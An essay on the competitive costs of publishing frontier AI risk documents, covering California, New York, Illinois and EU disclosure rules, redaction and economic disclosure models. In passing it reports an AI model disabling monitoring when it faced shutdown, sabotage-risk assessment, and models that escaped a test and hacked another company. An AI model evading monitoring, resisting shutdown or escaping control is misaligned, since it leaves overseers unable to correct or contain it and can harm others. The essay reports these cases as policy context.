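# The Competitive Costs of Publishing Frontier AI Risk Management Documents

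## The documents, the publishing duties and the claim that publishing costs little

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, regularly write documents about how those models could cause a catastrophe and what the company is doing to prevent one. Some are policies, some are test reports, and a few are arguments, similar to legal briefs, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under California's law, for instance, a catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and an AI model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime on its own, or escaped its developer's control.

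For several years, AI companies published frontier risk management documents voluntarily. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require much of this publication. People who propose further disclosure rules often argue that publishing should cost almost nothing because the documents already exist. This is partly right, but how far depends on the documents and costs being considered.

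### What the documents contain

A frontier AI framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its April 2025 version defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during the development of one that reaches Critical. A framework covers all of a company's advanced models, changes only occasionally, and contains few test results.

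Test results go in the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a particular model. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card for o1. When testers led the model to believe that it faced shutdown for pursuing its goal and that someone was monitoring its actions, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time.

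A "transparency report" is the public report that US state laws require with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. In California, the report must give basic facts: the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If OpenAI put all of this into a new model's system card, it would meet the requirement with a document it was going to publish anyway.

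The EU has its own version, the Model Report, which is more detailed than a system card usually is. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send one to the EU AI Office, in confidence, before they put a model on the European market. The company describes the model's architecture, documents how it identified and reduced each risk, and justifies its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also supplies raw material, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can judge the results itself.

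The last document is the risk report, a developer's reasoned assessment of how much risk its models pose. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Such an argument relies on facts about how the company uses and monitors its own model, which rivals have few other ways to learn.

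### Public, filed and internal documents

Frameworks, system cards, transparency reports and some risk reports are already public, so asking a company to publish them "because they already exist" asks for nothing new. The remaining questions concern the material the company left out or redacted, and whether it would keep publishing in the same detail if the law did not require it.

Other finished documents go only to a regulator. They include EU Model Reports and the summaries that large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Reports of serious safety incidents go to the same office, and Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the public cannot get them through a records request, a rule meant to protect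 companies' trade secrets as well as cybersecurity and public safety. Illinois will add a borderline case, the unredacted report of a yearly outside audit, which the developer keeps and state officials may ask to see.

Publishing these filings would add little expense because they are already written, but it could still do the company a lot of competitive harm. The company wrote them for a reader who had promised confidentiality, and it may have included information it would never have told a competitor.

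Developers also have documents that they never share outside the company, such as evaluation logs, incident post-mortems, drafts of safety arguments and messages in which staff argue over whether a model is ready. The argument that publishing takes little effort because the documents already exist is weakest here. Before the logs could be published, somebody would have to explain them for outsiders, remove employees' names and check for usable attack instructions. Staff who expected publication might also write differently in future.

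A proposal to "publish what already exists" can therefore mean leaving things roughly as they are, publishing a confidential file, or turning working papers into public documents. Showing that one of these would be a small burden for developers does little to show that the other two would be.

### What the laws require, and what companies may remove

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Governor's office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

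The central provisions are in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), an online copy of the statute. A large developer must publish its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. It must also publish the transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

Subdivision (f) of the same section lets a developer redact the documents it publishes under the law where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Keeping this information makes sense only if someone might later ask for it, presumably the state's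 Attorney General in an enforcement case. But the subdivision contains no procedure for requesting it and assigns no official to compare the two versions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text is close to California's, and its redaction rules appear to follow the same model. The main differences are that New York requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

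Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 1, 2028. From then on, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed the framework and reporting rules. The auditor does not judge whether the models are safe. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full text while it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

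A Californian developer publishes the whole document except for redactions, while a signatory of the EU Code gives the whole document to the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, the signatory publishes a summary of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it complies with the underlying AI Act.

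| Regime | What a large developer must publish | What it may remove | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report with each new model | Trade secrets; matter affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; whatever other law protects | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | Apparently much the same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
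| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Similar to California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 10.2 | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary for managing systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | Duties since August 2, 2025; AI Office can enforce since August 2, 2026 |

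These rules may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The following month, California adopted what the governor's office calls the country's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). A further proposal, the Assure Act, would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, December 7, 2026).

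Congress could override all three state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. The House bill that comes closest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. As first written, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would replace this ban with a federal floor, so more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised text had not been published by the end of November. A separate Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

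In a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praises the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards in place of fifty different ones. A single federal standard would save companies money by letting them prepare one document instead of several, but rivals would learn just as much from reading that document.

### The kinds of cost, and what to compare

Proprietary cost is the profit a firm loses because competitors learn something useful from what it discloses. Suppose a firm discloses in a system card that an unusual training method made its model much better at biology. A rival that was about to give up on that method might spend heavily on it instead.

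Preparation cost is the staff time and fees needed to write, review and redact a document for publication. Legal exposure is the risk that a court, a regulator or an opponent uses a published statement against the firm. SB 53 adds to that risk by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Security cost is the harm that results when publication helps an attacker. For example, a precise account of how a filter catches questions about nerve agents would also help someone get past it. The public bears much of that harm, so it should be considered separately from the firm's commercial interests.

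Companies also dislike embarrassment. A test result can make a firm look careless without teaching its competitors anything.

SB 53 does not list embarrassment or legal exposure as grounds for redaction. A company that wants to withhold a paragraph for either reason has to cite another ground, and "trade secret" is the easiest one to interpret broadly. A redaction marked as a trade secret is therefore weak evidence that publishing the text would harm the company competitively.

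The cost of publishing a document is how much worse off the firm is than if it had written the same document and kept it private. Anything the firm would spend in both cases doesn't count. If a risk report takes twenty weeks of staff time to research and write, and two more weeks to redact and clear with lawyers, only the last two weeks are a cost of publishing, while the first twenty, which may be a real burden, are the cost of a duty to assess risk.

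Likewise, only the legal exposure that publishing adds should count. Keeping a document private still carries legal risk, since a court can order a company to hand over internal files and an employee can take them to the authorities. This comparison assumes that the document would be the same whether or not it was published, but people may write differently when they know that the public will read their work.

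### The case that publishing costs little

The California Report gives the fullest statement of the low-cost view. Newsom commissioned it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, and the final version was published on June 17, 2025. Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse any particular bill, but three weeks after it was published, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill. His office credited the report's recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

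Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with security, trade secrets and innovation, but argue that in the AI industry it does not yet have to. Because norms in AI are immature, they reason, companies are still some way inside the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. They conclude that the public can have more transparency at "minimal, if any, cost" to the other goals.

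Major AI developers have room to disclose more. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 of them on what they disclose, and the average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce those risks, and 15% for the models' effects once in use.

But low index scores alone cannot show that companies could disclose more without harming their competitive position. A company would get the same low score whether it disclosed little because nobody had pressed it to, as Bommasani and colleagues suppose, or because it had judged that disclosing more would put it at a disadvantage.

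Their narrower arguments are stronger. A developer loses little or no competitive advantage by publishing what its competitors already know. This is true almost by definition, and it probably covers a good deal, such as the broad categories of danger that every large developer tests for. On security, a company can likewise describe a risk in general terms without much danger, particularly if the risk has already appeared in other models. For commercial information too sensitive to publish, Bommasani and colleagues suggest disclosure to the government instead, provided the government can keep it safe.

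They also point out that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, which makes sharing it considerably cheaper. That is a sound reason to expect lower preparation costs, but not lower proprietary costs, because a company's most valuable secrets are also already written down. They even predict savings on legal costs, because companies with good, independently verified safety practices would face fewer lawsuits. That could happen, but a company with poor practices should expect more lawsuits, and would have the most reason to resist publishing.

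Firms' practices before the laws took effect also support the claim that publishing costs little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 and four more joined later, and the commitments include publishing safety frameworks. A firm that publishes a framework voluntarily presumably thinks the benefits exceed the costs. A law that requires the same framework then adds little beyond some legal risk and the loss of the freedom to stop publishing.

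Together, these points make a good case that a publishing duty should add little cost when a company writes the document anyway, already publishes something like it, and may redact whatever would help a rival. Companies dispute even this, and their objections need separate discussion. The case does not extend to every internal document. Firms choose to publish what they expect to cost them little, so their voluntary disclosures are the weakest evidence about the cost of publishing what they withhold. For sensitive commercial material, which could include much of a Model Report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend disclosure to the government and do not claim that publication would cost little.

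### Who checks the redactions?

The claim that publishing costs little relies heavily on the right to redact. Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, thinks that right is far too broad. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined the California, New York, Illinois and Michigan bills shortly before SB 53 became law.

Information is a trade secret if the firm keeps it secret and it has commercial value because it is secret. Hattingh argues that almost anything at an AI company can meet these conditions. Model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) clearly do, and training data, system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work can too. The fact that a developer is pursuing some capability might also qualify, as might the developer's testing procedures, which readers need to judge a safety claim.

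Hattingh sees two ways that letting companies redact trade secrets could go wrong. In the first, a developer acting in good faith invents an efficient safety test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer therefore removes the whole description, and the public can no longer tell how the company tested its model. In the second, a company wants to remove a passage for some other reason and has an arguable claim that it is a trade secret. Usually only a court settles such claims, and the company's own label stands until one does.

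Hattingh considers the checks in the bills weak. Developers must justify redactions, but no rule defines what counts as a sufficient justification. Outside California, the attorney general could ask for the unredacted text but was not required to, and the bills didn't specify what should happen next. Auditors chosen by the developer are unlikely to have the expertise or the interest to argue over trade-secret law. SB 53 as enacted fits this description, since it requires only that the developer explain its redactions and keep the original text. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with Scott Singer and others, Ziosi (2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims, but the statute does not provide for such verification of redactions.

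If anything, this supports the claim that publishing does companies little competitive harm, since a company that can remove whatever it likes should lose very little to its rivals. But Hattingh's critique casts doubt on how much the public gets in return. A disclosure rule can do a company little harm because the information was harmless to share or because the company took the valuable parts out first, and measuring the company's losses won't show which.

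Hattingh proposes two changes. The first is a public interest exception that would stop developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information people need to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. Under the second, developers would submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after giving the company a hearing. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow challenges of this kind.

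Hattingh also argues that the Constitution gives states a reason to act early. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and US law treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted later, when the promise no longer applied. The Court asked whether the company could reasonably expect its information to stay secret. In 2002 a federal appeals court found that tobacco companies had such an expectation even without an explicit promise, because the law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. AI developers have been redacting under SB 53's unqualified exemption since January 2026. The longer they do so, the stronger their argument that they expected to be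 able to continue, and the harder it may become for a state to demand the redacted passages without compensating them.

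## What economic models of disclosure predict

When a developer redacts a paragraph, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it is protecting a trade secret or hiding a poor test result. Economists have studied versions of this problem since around 1980, mostly by asking what companies will choose to tell their investors. Their models help predict which firms would publish without a law and how much firms would lose if a law made them all publish.

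### Why silence should look like bad news

If disclosure costs nothing and readers can check it, almost every firm should disclose, even one with mediocre news. Economists call this result "unraveling". Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached it independently in 1981, according to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture notes.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold some of them but cannot lie. The buyer notices any omission and assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

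In the Stanford course lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith gives an example in which student grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 show their grades. An employer who sees no grade assumes the average of the rest, which is 2.9, so every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to show theirs. Once they do, the average among the silent students drops to 2.45, which gives those above 2.45 a reason to disclose too. This continues until everyone has disclosed except perhaps students with exactly 2.0, who gain nothing by it.

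If AI developers were in this position, transparency laws would make little difference. The developer with the best safety results would publish them, the next best would publish to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and customers would assume that any developer still silent had very bad results.

But the argument depends on strong assumptions. One is that publishing is free. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) lists three others: everyone knows that the firm has the information, the firm tells the truth if it discloses anything, and it cares how investors value it. California's SB 53 makes some of these assumptions more realistic. It bans materially false statements, which makes lying riskier, and requires firms to describe their redactions, which makes gaps visible.

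The law can't do much about readers' limited attention. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the data. The salesman reports only the most favorable items, and the buyer allows for this but never learns how bad the others are. Someone who reads only the main results in a long system card is in much the same position.

### How a fixed cost keeps firms silent

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added to the model a fixed cost of disclosure, which might arise because competitors learn something useful. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) restates the model and reviews the research that followed.

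Call the firm's true value x and the cost of disclosure c. If the firm discloses, investors value it at x − c. If it stays silent, they value it at the average of all the firms that stay silent. Firms with a high x gain by disclosing and firms with a low x do not, so there is a threshold, T, at which a firm gets the same valuation either way:

T − c = the average value of firms below T

Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and disclosure costs 10. A firm worth exactly T does equally well whether it discloses and keeps T − 10 or stays silent and is valued at T/2, the average for firms below T. Setting these equal gives T = 20. Firms worth more than 20 disclose, while the rest stay silent and investors value each of them at 10. A firm worth 15, for example, would be left with only 5 if it disclosed. If disclosure costs 50 or more, even the best firm gains nothing by disclosing,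 so no firm does, and investors value every firm at 50.

Every firm in this example faces the same cost of publishing, but the firms that stay silent are those with the worst news. A silent firm could truthfully tell a regulator that publishing would cost it 10, but it would have published anyway if its news had been better. A firm therefore stays silent only when it has both secrets to protect and bad news to hide, so the two are not competing explanations for its silence.

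A law requiring every firm to publish would also hurt the silent firms for both reasons. The market value of a firm worth 4 would fall from 10 to −6, a loss of 16. Competitors would cause 10 of that loss, and the other 6 would come from investors, who had assumed the firm was worth as much as the average silent firm. A firm worth 18 would lose only 2, because investors would learn its true value, and the resulting gain of 8 would offset most of the harm from competitors. Only the 10 lost to competitors is a proprietary cost, but a company could easily describe its whole loss as competitive harm.

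The cost of a mandate depends heavily on how many firms already publish. In the example, four-fifths of firms publish without a law, so the law adds an average cost of only 2 per firm. If publishing cost 50, no firm would publish voluntarily, and the same law would cost every firm 50.

Verrecchia's disclosure cost, c, doesn't have to come from competitors, either. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. A test result would qualify if publishing it led to a lawsuit, even if no competitor read it. Economists' evidence of "proprietary costs" can therefore include legal exposure and sales lost because a disclosure embarrassed the firm.

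The example also assumes that investors and customers respond fully to what they learn. If each point of good news instead raised what they will pay by only a fifth of a point, and publishing still cost 10, even the firm worth 100 would only break even by publishing. The AI market may be closer to this case, since most customers presumably choose a model for its abilities and price and give little weight to its risk report. A modest competitive cost could then keep nearly every developer from publishing, so widespread silence would not show that the cost was high.

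Firms can stay silent even when publishing is free if readers are unsure whether they have anything to publish. Smith describes a 1985 model of this by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye. If half the firms in the example knew nothing about their own value, investors could not distinguish them from informed firms that chose to stay silent. Investors would value every silent firm at about 41, and informed firms worth less than that would not publish. This threshold is about twice the one produced by a cost of 10, even though the firms have no secrets to protect.

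In AI, a missing result may mean that the developer never ran the test. Requiring developers to list the tests they had run would rule out this explanation without revealing any results. A marked redaction also rules it out, since it shows that the text exists. When information is known to exist but is withheld, as when listed companies redact contracts they must file, Smith thinks disclosure costs are the more likely explanation.

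### When the cost depends on how rivals react

A fixed disclosure cost simplifies the model, but a competitor's reaction depends on what it reads. When Verrecchia replaced the fixed cost with a rival's reaction, he found that a firm might no longer withhold information. In this version, two firms decide how much to produce, and only one knows how strong demand will be. If that firm reveals strong demand, its rival produces more and takes some of its revenue. The informed firm still discloses everything if it wants a high valuation today.

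This happens because the rival, like the investors, draws conclusions from silence. A firm whose news is slightly better than the average silent firm's gives away only slightly more to the rival by disclosing it than by staying silent, and investors value the firm more highly. Disclosure has no fixed cost that would stop the unraveling. The firm would earn more if it could commit in advance never to disclose, but once it has good news it wants to publish. So the fact that rivals would use some information does not by itself explain why a company keeps it secret.

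Other models include companies that have not yet entered the market. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) describes an established firm facing one potential entrant. Good news would raise the firm's valuation but might attract the entrant, while bad news would do the reverse. If the entrant already expects a profitable market, or can enter cheaply, it will probably enter anyway, so the firm discloses to please investors. If the entrant is pessimistic or entry is expensive, disclosure could determine whether it enters, so the firm may withhold some or all of its news.

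In this model, the threat of entry gives some firms a reason to publish, because a firm with poor prospects wants potential competitors to know that its prospects are poor. Darrough later acknowledged that the model gives disproportionate weight to deterring entry, partly to highlight proprietary costs.

In Wagenhofer (1990), *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent*, the outsider can be a competitor or anyone else who might harm the firm and is more likely to do so after hearing good news. In some outcomes the firm discloses middling news but withholds both bad news and news good enough to provoke the opponent. A regulator could play this role for an AI developer. Investors might welcome an impressive new capability, but it would also attract stricter oversight, so the developer might stay silent to avoid that oversight rather than to protect itself from rivals.

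Among firms already in the market, the effect of disclosure depends on how they compete and what the information is about. Darrough compared two standard models, Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, and Bertrand competition, in which firms choose their prices.

When a firm learns that demand will be strong for everyone, whether it gains by sharing the news depends on how firms compete. If they choose quantities, a rival that learns this will produce more and push prices down, so the firm would rather keep quiet. If they choose prices, the rival will charge more, which helps the firm. News about a firm's own costs has the opposite effect. If firms choose quantities, a rival that learns the firm has low costs expects it to produce a lot and cuts back, which helps the firm. If they choose prices, the rival expects the firm to charge less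 and lowers its own price, which hurts the firm.

| What the firm learns | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for everyone's products | Withhold | Disclose |
| Its own costs | Disclose | Withhold |

Firms would choose these policies before learning their news, when they have to weigh good and bad news together. A firm that has promised to disclose its costs will sometimes have to reveal that they are high. HKU Business School's *Endogenous Costs, Market Competition, and Disclosure* explains that, under quantity competition, the firm gains more from disclosure when its costs are low than it loses when they are high.

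Once firms have learned their private information, rivals draw conclusions from silence, which makes withholding harder. The size of this effect depends on how similar the products are. Darrough measures similarity from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. In a numerical example where firms choose prices and everyone knows that the firms have learned their own costs, firms disclose those costs 99.8% of the time when similarity is 0.4, about 24% of the time at 0.95, and less than 5% at 0.99. If customers see the leading AI models as nearly interchangeable, developers have good reason to keep the cost of running them private.

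AI companies seem to compete on both quantity and price. They commit to data centers years ahead, which is like choosing a quantity, but they can change the price of using a model overnight. Smith suggests that quantity competition better describes markets where production is inflexible, and price competition those where it is flexible. Both Smith and Verrecchia warn that the results are very sensitive to such assumptions. *Voluntary disclosure under imperfect competition* provides some laboratory support for selective disclosure. In its quantity-setting experiment, participants tended to disclose bad news about industry-wide costs and withhold good news.

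Even the table's entry for costs under price competition may not hold. *Disclosing Endogenous Cost Information* (Jiang and Xiong, 2025) lets firms invest in reducing their costs, whereas earlier models treated costs as a matter of luck. In this model, firms disclose whether they compete on price or quantity. When they choose prices, disclosure helps them avoid an expensive race to cut costs, so they invest less and earn more, at consumers' expense. When they choose quantities, each firm discloses to discourage the other, but both invest heavily and earn less than if neither had disclosed.

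In the quantity case, firms publish voluntarily and are worse off for it. This weakens the argument that AI companies must think publication is worth it because they have published voluntarily in the past. Each firm may be right that it gains by publishing, given what its rivals do, even though the industry as a whole loses.

### One firm publishing alone, or all of them together

A company that publishes alone gives its rivals information without getting any from them in return. Under a common rule, it also gets to read what they publish. The competitive cost of publishing alone is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of publishing under a common rule.

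Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two developers, A and B, each lose 3 when the other reads their risk document and gain 4 when they read the other's. If only A publishes, A loses 3 and B gains 4. Neither would publish voluntarily, because each does better by not publishing, whatever the other does. But if a law requires both to publish, each loses 3 and gains 4, for a net gain of 1.

If the example also includes C, a rival that the law does not cover, C reads both documents and publishes nothing. A and B each have two readers but only one document to read, so each has a net loss of 2, while C gains 8. If the law covered C as well, all three would gain 2.

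| Who publishes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, with no third developer | −3 | +4 | n/a |
| A and B, with no third developer | +1 | +1 | n/a |
| A and B, while C only reads | −2 | −2 | +8 |
| A, B and C | +2 | +2 | +2 |

In Darrough's model, when two firms choose quantities and have private information about demand, neither will disclose it alone. If their products are different enough, though, both earn more when a regulator makes them disclose, and consumers benefit too. As products become more alike, the loss from informing a rival grows relative to the gain from learning the rival's information, and it exceeds that gain above a similarity of about 0.83. Below that point, the firms might reasonably lobby for mandatory disclosure even though neither would disclose voluntarily.

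Because of SB 53's revenue threshold, a smaller company with an advanced model can read its larger competitors' reports without publishing an equivalent. A foreign laboratory beyond the state's practical reach could do the same. Darrough notes that trade associations can keep their members' information from outsiders, which a public disclosure rule cannot do. Sharing within a closed group would keep the information from these rivals, but also from the public.

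The illustration also treats A and B as equals, as Darrough's model does. If A is well ahead, it might lose 6 when B reads its document and gain only 1 from reading B's, so a rule covering both would still leave A 5 worse off. The leader may also be the developer outsiders most need information about. In the model in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020), the more a firm knows that others don't, the more disclosure costs it. A leading lab's objection to a common rule could therefore be sincere even if most of its competitors would gain from the rule.

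Firms may also publish information to prevent a law from being passed. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, show that firms facing the threat of stricter rules will increase their disclosure, mostly by just enough to prevent those rules. Often this works only if some firms disclose more than others, which gives each firm an incentive to leave the extra disclosure to its competitors. If AI companies published their early safety frameworks partly for this reason, then publication was worth its competitive cost to them, but that cost may still have been large. They might also publish less detail once the threat had passed.

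### Which parts of a risk document a competitor could use

A risk document contains many kinds of information, so assigning it a single cost would be misleading. Smith usefully distinguishes information by whether good news for the firm is good or bad news for its rivals. Evidence that a company is far ahead may discourage competitors. Details that help them with their own technology impose a cost on the company closer to Verrecchia's fixed amount.

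Most test results are less sensitive. A rival can learn roughly what a model can do from its score on a dangerous-capability test, but not how to build one. Once the model is public, rivals can run many of the same tests themselves. Competitors could learn from OpenAI's finding about o1 and its monitoring that such behavior was worth testing for, but they could hardly have used the figure to win the market. The more plausible risks of publishing such results are embarrassment and legal exposure. The test method can be more sensitive, as in Hattingh's example of the easily copied safety test.

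Unraveling should also work best for test results, because a careful reader can ask why a standard test is missing. Developers can respond by being vague. Verrecchia describes a model in which nobody can check what a firm tells its competitor. The firm gives a range that contains the truth, and the range has to be wider the further apart the two firms' interests are. A statement that an AI model is below OpenAI's "High" level of capability gives such a range. By Milgrom's reasoning, a skeptical reader should assume that a developer who gives only the range has a model near the top of it.

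Safeguards are easier to copy. A detailed account of how a filter works could save a competitor months of engineering, which is a proprietary cost to the developer that publishes it. But the models assume that whatever helps a rival hurts the firm, and this may be wrong for safety. If one company's accident would bring stricter rules or lost customers for the whole industry, a developer benefits when its rivals adopt better protections. The security risk is more serious, and because much of it falls on the public, a company that considers only its profits might publish too much about its safeguards.

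The case for secrecy is clearest for training methods, because a competitor that learns them knows what to do and often what not to waste money on. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* models a company with a cheaper way of making its product. Disclosure discourages the company's rival by revealing how efficient the company is, but it also lets the rival copy part of the method to become more efficient. The more the rival can copy, the less the company gains from discouraging it. An AI developer could therefore sensibly announce that it had halved its training costs but refuse to explain how. Readers of a risk report may need some of the explanation, for instance if the method affects whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, but they rarely need enough to reproduce the method.

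Some figures on computing power are more sensitive than others. Announcing a huge data center can persuade rivals to scale back, as in Jiang and Xiong's model of firms that compete on quantity, and it may also impress investors. A breakdown of how much computing a company uses at each stage of training could help rivals copy its methods. The cost of answering a typical request would show them how far the company could cut its prices. A risk report could usually give the total computing used in training, where it matters for judging the model's abilities, and leave out the breakdown and the cost per request.

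A competitor could act most quickly on news of unreleased capabilities. It might bring forward a launch, cut its prices or move researchers to the same problem. It might also conclude that it was too far behind to catch up, so the economic models do not show whether the developer would lose by disclosing. In the entry models, proof of a profitable new capability could also attract companies that had been undecided about entering the market. These effects matter more for risk reports on internal AI models than for California's transparency reports, which are not due until a model is deployed.

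Much of this cost fades with time, and Verrecchia notes that a firm may delay disclosure for that reason. If the cost in the earlier example fell from 10 to 2, the threshold would fall from 20 to 4, and most of the silent firms would publish. A capability that was secret in March may be on sale in June, and competitors would learn little from a report that described it in June. Delay reduces the cost much less when the report describes a training method that rivals still have not discovered. It also makes any report less useful to people who want to act on a risk before the model is released.

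Nearly all these models also treat the firm's information as given, but AI developers decide which tests to run. Verrecchia discusses cases in which a firm does best by committing never to learn something, because knowing it would lead to costly disclosures later. A developer that had to publish every alarming result would have a similar reason to avoid tests that might produce one. California limits this problem by requiring summaries of risk assessments, but developers still write the frameworks that determine what those assessments cover.

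## What companies say publication would cost

Economic models can show when a firm would want to hide information from its rivals, but not how much it would lose by publishing it. Companies should know more about those losses than anyone else. Some have answered researchers' questions about them, and others have made stronger claims in lobbying papers and in court, where a high estimate helps their case.

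### When managers can choose what rivals see

British accounting rules once required medium-sized private companies to file public accounts, but let them pay for an abbreviated version that left out their sales and cost of sales. Shareholders still received the full accounts and banks got their information directly, so the abbreviated version hid the figures mainly from outsiders such as competitors, customers and suppliers.

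Dedman and Lennox (2009), in *Perceived competition, profitability and the withholding of information about sales*, sent a questionnaire to 3,197 of these companies and received usable replies from 1,010. They asked managers how many competitors they had, how likely new ones were to enter the market, and how sensitive their customers were to price. Managers who reported stronger competition on any of these measures were more likely to withhold the figures. More profitable companies were also more likely to withhold them, presumably because they had more to lose if rivals imitated them. Industry concentration, which earlier studies had used to measure competition, was a poor predictor of whether companies withheld the figures.

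A 1995 government estimate put the extra cost of abbreviated accounts at only £100 to £250, yet nearly half the companies did not pay it. In a follow-up survey, nearly a third of the companies that filed full accounts gave this expense as their main reason. Hiding sales and costs from rivals was apparently worth less than about £250 to them. It was worth at least £100 to the companies that did pay, but the study cannot show how much more. Dedman and Lennox warn that their result may not apply to decisions with higher stakes.

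In 1918 a British government committee advised against making companies publish profit and loss accounts, because it thought this would give their competitors an unfair advantage. Since 1967, even private companies have had to file accounts publicly.

Small AI companies report similar fears. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people at vendors and ten in government, and on 39 completed AI FactSheets. The FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments use when they buy AI systems, and a coalition of those governments keeps a public registry of completed forms. One vendor feared that a public-records request could put its answers "right into your competitor's hands". Another did not want to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors were especially protective of how they write prompts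 and fine-tune models.

Fear of competitors explains only some of the gaps in the forms. Of the 39 forms, 22 gave little or no relevant information on training data, and 21 reported no performance results. A rival might copy a fine-tuning method but could do very little with an accuracy score. Kuehnert and colleagues found other reasons for the gaps. Many vendors treated the form as marketing, and those who had built on another company's model often did not know what data it was trained on. The vendor who worried about public-records requests also said that sharing more had led to better opportunities with governments.

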